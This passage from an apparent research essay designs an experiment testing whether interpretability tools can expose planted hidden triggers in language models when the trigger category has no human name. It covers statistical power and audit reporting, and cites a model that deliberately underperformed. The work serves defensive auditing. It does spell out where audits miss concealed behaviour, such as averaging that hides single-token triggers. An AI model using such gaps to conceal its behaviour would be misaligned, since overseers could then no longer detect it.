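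A panel of people and language models would then try to describe each group, and researchers would score the descriptions by how well they identified new members. The experiment should include groups with a range of scores, so that researchers can measure how much audit success falls as the scores fall. If they kept only the groups the panel couldn't describe, auditors would almost certainly fail too, and the result would be circular. Pierucci and colleagues imagine a feature that fires on a deceptive promise, an unexpected turn in a piece of music and an exception that changes the meaning of a legal rule. "Violated expectation" would describe it roughly, so a group like this would score somewhere in the middle.

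### Matching the arms

If dogs appeared in 1% of messages and a nameless cluster in 0.1%, auditors would see ten times as many examples of the dog trigger. They might then do better on that trigger only because they had more evidence. Researchers can prevent this by choosing triggers that are equally common in the text auditors use.

Models also need to show the behaviour equally often, since a model that recommends a walk after 90% of trigger messages is easier to investigate than one that does so after 50%. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) closely matched these rates by adjusting the learning rate and the amount of training data. For a given behaviour, most of their models had a rate within 6 percentage points of a reference model's. They also checked that the behaviour rarely appeared without its trigger (in 0.14% of answers on average)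 and that a language model could not easily guess it from ordinary outputs.

Even after this matching, activation oracles and other tools revealed the same behaviour much better in some models than in others, depending on the training method. Every arm should therefore have the same mix of training methods. Otherwise, one arm might seem harder to audit because its models were trained with a method that leaves fewer traces.

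Rule complexity is harder to match. Researchers could measure it by counting how many labelled examples a simple learner needs when its only input is which words each message contains. They cannot use the length of an English description, because categories with a name would then always count as simpler, and matching on length would remove the difference the experiment is meant to study. The dog messages could be divided equally among beagles, poodles, corgis and greyhounds. For a learner with no prior information about dogs, this list is no simpler than umbrellas, onions, violins and bridges. If auditors still did better with the dogs, the number of separate cases could not explain the difference.

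Finally, researchers would train a simple classifier to recognise trigger messages from the model's activations, and choose triggers that it recognises about equally well across the arms. This rules out one arm being harder because the activations contain less information about its triggers. The classifier should also work on the original model, before the behaviour is planted, because in the trained model it might succeed by detecting that a recommendation to take a walk is coming, without distinguishing dogs from anything else.

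### Scoring reports by prediction

A grader may have no correct description of a nameless cluster to use, but a reader can still use the report to predict what the model will do. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) evaluated explanations of real model behaviour by a similar standard. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 answers when the function's inputs were named "max" and "min", but in only 1 of 30 when they were named "a" and "b". An explanation that attributes the error to the names correctly predicts this change.

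Karvonen and colleagues then found that activation oracles, NLAs and SAEs did not help a language model predict the effects of such edits. The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the edited part of the prompt and the resulting behaviour, but rarely connected them. When an edit changed the behaviour, the NLA's descriptions stated the causal link only 0.6% of the time.

They also filtered out some effects they did not expect anyone to predict from a property a reader could currently describe, such as a story's main character changing from Sarah to Anna after a small rewording. Their main conclusions were the same without the filters. An experiment on nameless triggers would have to keep these effects, because some may result from groupings that people do not recognise.

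Each reader receives a report and 100 new messages, half of which cause the model to recommend a walk. The equal split matters because, if only 1% of the messages were triggers, a reader who always predicted "no walk" would be 99% accurate. The messages include near misses, such as loose fits in the tight-fit arm, and pairs that differ in one detail, such as a beagle replaced by a rabbit. An audit succeeds if the reader gets at least 80 of the 100 right, which someone tossing a coin would do less than once in a billion attempts.

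The answers come from running the model, since it may not have learned exactly the rule the researchers intended. If training on four breeds of dog also made it recommend walks to people who ask about wolves, a report that mentions wolves should score better than one that does not. Some readers should receive a report about a different model, to show how well they can guess from the messages alone. At least some readers should be people. The machine-only synonyms that Hewitt and colleagues found suggest that a language model might correctly interpret an odd word in a report that a person would misunderstand.

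### Finding where the information is lost

A low score could mean that the tool missed the trigger or that the report failed to describe it. To find out which, researchers can compare four sets of predictions on the same 100 messages. The first comes from the classifier, and the second from the activity of the tool's best feature, with no label. The third comes from a reader of the audit report. The fourth comes from a reader of the best description that careful people and language models can write after seeing many correctly sorted messages. The accuracies below are invented to show three possible results.

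| What went wrong | Classifier | Best feature | Audit report | Best description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tool did not isolate the trigger | 95% | 60% | 55% | 90% |
| The labeller missed a good description | 95% | 90% | 60% | 90% |
| Nobody found a good description | 95% | 90% | 60% | 60% |

An NLA has no fixed features, but researchers can rebuild the activations from its text and run the classifier on them. If the classifier still detects the triggers while people reading the text do not, the text contains information that people cannot use.

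If nobody finds a good description, there may still be one that a better writer could find. Researchers could also give some readers sorted examples instead of a description. If those readers then predicted 85 of the 100 messages correctly, people would be able to learn the category even though nobody had described it. An audit could then report the category by example, much as the grandmasters studied positions from AlphaZero.

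### What each view predicts

All three views expect auditors to do well with dogs, but they differ on the other arms.

| Arm | Limit view | Convergence view | Tool view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist word | Slightly lower success than for dogs | Similar to dogs | Similar to dogs if the auditor knows the word |
| Word in another language | Lower in English than in Korean | Similar in both languages | Similar once the labeller finds a phrase |
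| Unrelated cases | Much lower | Perhaps lower, but such triggers are rare in practice | Similar if reports can be long enough |
| Nameless cluster | Lowest, even with better tools | Few clusters qualify for this arm | Lower now, but improves with better tools |

The tight-fit example shows that a short English phrase can replace a Korean verb, so low success in English would not by itself favour the limit view. If the tool view is right, the difference in success between English and Korean should disappear when labellers see near misses and have more time. If the difference remained, that would support the limit view, but it would show only a limit of English vocabulary, not of human concepts in general.

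Comparing the unrelated cases with the nameless clusters is more informative. If auditors did equally badly with both, the main problem would probably be that the category's members have nothing obvious in common, whether or not people have concepts for them. If auditors did well with umbrellas, onions, violins and bridges but badly with matched nameless clusters, the limit view would have strong support, because auditors could manage a long list of concepts but would struggle when nobody could supply the list.

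The clearest test of the convergence view comes before any audits begin. If models mostly develop human categories, the panel should be able to describe nearly all the groups that are stable and affect the output. Suppose researchers find 1,000 such groups and the panel describes 990 of them well. Triggers that people can't describe well would then seem rare, even if auditors failed on all of the other ten. If the panel could not describe 400 of them well, the claim that models share most of our categories would be much harder to defend.

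To test the tool view, researchers would have to repeat the audits with a better labeller or a larger SAE. Suppose success with current tools is 50% for dogs and 35% for nameless clusters. If better tools raised these figures to 70% and 68%, most of the original gap would have come from the tools. If the figures instead rose to 70% and 36%, better tools would have helped almost only with categories that people can already describe.

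### How many models the experiment needs

Suppose researchers want to detect a fall in audit success from 50% in one arm to 35% in another. They accept a 5% chance of reporting a difference where none exists and want an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of this size. If every audit is independent, the number needed in each arm is

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.35 \times 0.65\,]}{(0.5-0.35)^2} \approx 166.4$$

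which rounds up to 167. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and 80%.

Repeated audits of the same model are not independent, because some models and triggers are easier than others. In AuditBench, for example, Sheshadri and colleagues found that chat alone revealed some behaviours far more often than others. With *m* audits per model and a correlation of ρ between their results, the required number grows by a factor of

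$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

This factor is 8.5 for 16 audits per model and an assumed correlation of 0.5. Each arm then needs about 1,420 audits, or 89 models, so five arms need 445 models. A correlation of 0.5 is high, because it would mean that auditors almost always succeed with some models and almost always fail with others. With a correlation of 0.2, each arm would need only 42 models.

Auditing each model 16 times is also inefficient, as the figures for a correlation of 0.5 show.

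| Audits per model | Models per arm | Audits per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 167 | 167 |
| 4 | 105 | 420 |
| 16 | 89 | 1,424 |

Going from 4 to 16 audits per model reduces the number of models needed by only 16 per arm but requires more than three times as many audits. For all 30 combinations of trigger, tool and language, the total would be 12,600 audits with 4 per model and 42,720 with 16. Which design is cheaper depends on how much training a model costs compared with auditing one. Even with unlimited audits, each arm would still need at least 84 models.

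Researchers would probably compare each of the other four arms with the dog arm, and making four comparisons raises the probability that at least one shows a difference by chance. Dividing the 5% significance threshold among them raises the requirement to 126 models per arm, or 630 altogether, at 16 audits per model. Zhong and colleagues trained 720 models, so this is feasible, but theirs had only 2 billion parameters. The experiment would cost far more with models as large as those in AuditBench.

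Failing to detect a difference would only weakly support the tool view. If both arms had a success rate of 50%, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would extend about 11 percentage points in each direction, so nameless triggers could still have a real disadvantage of 10 points. Researchers should decide beforehand the largest difference they would treat as negligible, and would need more models to rule out anything larger.

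### What auditors can report now

Until someone runs such an experiment, auditors can at least report what their descriptions leave out. If they use an SAE or an NLA, they can publish the share of variance that the reconstruction fails to recover for each layer and kind of input. They can also list the inputs with the largest errors, because an average may hide a serious failure on a few hundred messages.

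Unexplained variance is not enough by itself, since Bazzani and Mossing found that reconstruction could improve while descriptions became less useful for some audit tasks. Auditors should also state which parts of the text they examined. NLAs are too expensive to run on every token of a long transcript, but averaging the activations over many tokens reduces the cost. When Bazzani and Mossing did this, secret words became harder to recover because they appeared mainly at the start of an answer. Signs that the model had made something up became easier to find, until the average covered more text than the invented passage. An audit based on averages could therefore miss a trigger that affects only one token.

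Audit reports should cover discarded features separately, giving their number, their share of total activity and what happens when they are suppressed. For example, an auditor might report that the tool discarded 1,200 of 4,000 features as incoherent, and that 15 of these each changed more than 1% of the model's answers when suppressed. Giving serial numbers and examples for those 15 is more urgent than naming them.

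Auditors can also report suspicious inputs without explaining what connects them. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) ranks prompts by how unusually a model behaves on them and leaves the interpretation to a human auditor. Multiple-choice questions stood out clearly in the ranking for a Gemma-2 model that deliberately underperformed. Prompts that merely resemble a trigger can also rank high, so auditors would still have to test the top-ranked prompts. For the refund company, such a ranking might put many of the 300 messages near the top before anyone knew what they had in common.

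For features that affect the output, labellers in several languages can each write a label, and auditors can publish how well each label predicts the feature's activity on new text. Each language needs at least two independent labels, because labels also vary within a language. If two English labels predict correctly 60% and 63% of the time and two Korean ones 88% and 91%, the auditor should find out what the Korean labels describe and look for an English phrase for it. If all the labels predict poorly, the auditor should leave the feature unnamed and publish its examples and its measured effect on the model.
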